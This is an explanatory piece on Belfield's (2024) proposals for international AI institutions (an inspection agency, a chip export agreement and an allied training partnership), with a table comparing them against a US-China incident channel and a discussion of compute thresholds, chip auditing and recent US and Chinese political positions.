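In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) sets out three international institutions, two of them modelled on the nuclear order. An International AI Agency would develop common safeguards for large training runs, check that states follow them, and help share the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only states that meet the agency's standards could import advanced chips. The third is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at guarded sites.

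| Institution | Whom a state has to trust | What someone has to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US-China incident channel** (agreed in 2026) | The other side's warnings | Nothing in advance | Prevents no incident by itself |
| **International AI Agency** | The inspectors, with access to sensitive sites | Which data centres train large models | Misses dangerous abilities that need little compute |
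| **Secure Chips Agreement** | The other countries that supply chips | Where each chip is and who uses it | Loses force once an excluded state makes its own chips |
| **Allied partnership** | Washington, and the other allies | Security at the shared sites | Leaves China outside, free to start its own project |

Belfield's case depends on training being visible. He sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A training run above that threshold would need about 29,000 H100 chips for 100 days, assuming the developer got 40% of the chips' top speed on 16-bit numbers. A run that large would be hard to hide. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late reply might mean that the chip was busy with a secret training run, and the auditors would learn nothing about the content of its work.

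Chips are also easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect, because fewer companies are involved in making them. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each type of nuclear equipment and material covered by international export guidelines, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. He concedes that his proposals would lose much of their appeal if better algorithms reduced the need for compute, or if developers could spread training across many sites.

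An inspection agency requires the least trust between rivals, because they can rely partly on inspectors instead. But the United States and China would have to admit foreign inspectors to data centres that may also do military work. Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" rules that out for now. China's preference for working through the United Nations seems more compatible with an agency, but Chinese officials have not said they would admit inspectors.

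The chip agreement relies on countries wanting to import chips. That should work on a country with no chip industry, such as Brazil. It is much less likely to work on China, which has already accepted a chip shortage to help its own manufacturers. A ban on imports would also not stop Huawei from supplying states that refused the agency's standards.

The allied partnership requires the least cooperation from Beijing at first, since Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to its last phase. But the allies would have to commit money and their best researchers to a project led by Washington, after an American order cut off their companies' access to Fable 5 overnight. On 20 November Trump gave them another reason to hesitate when he said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. He admitted that he had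 not yet discussed the idea with his advisers. If he imposed the ban, a shared project would have to keep its American machines in the United States, and the allies would need Washington's permission to use them.
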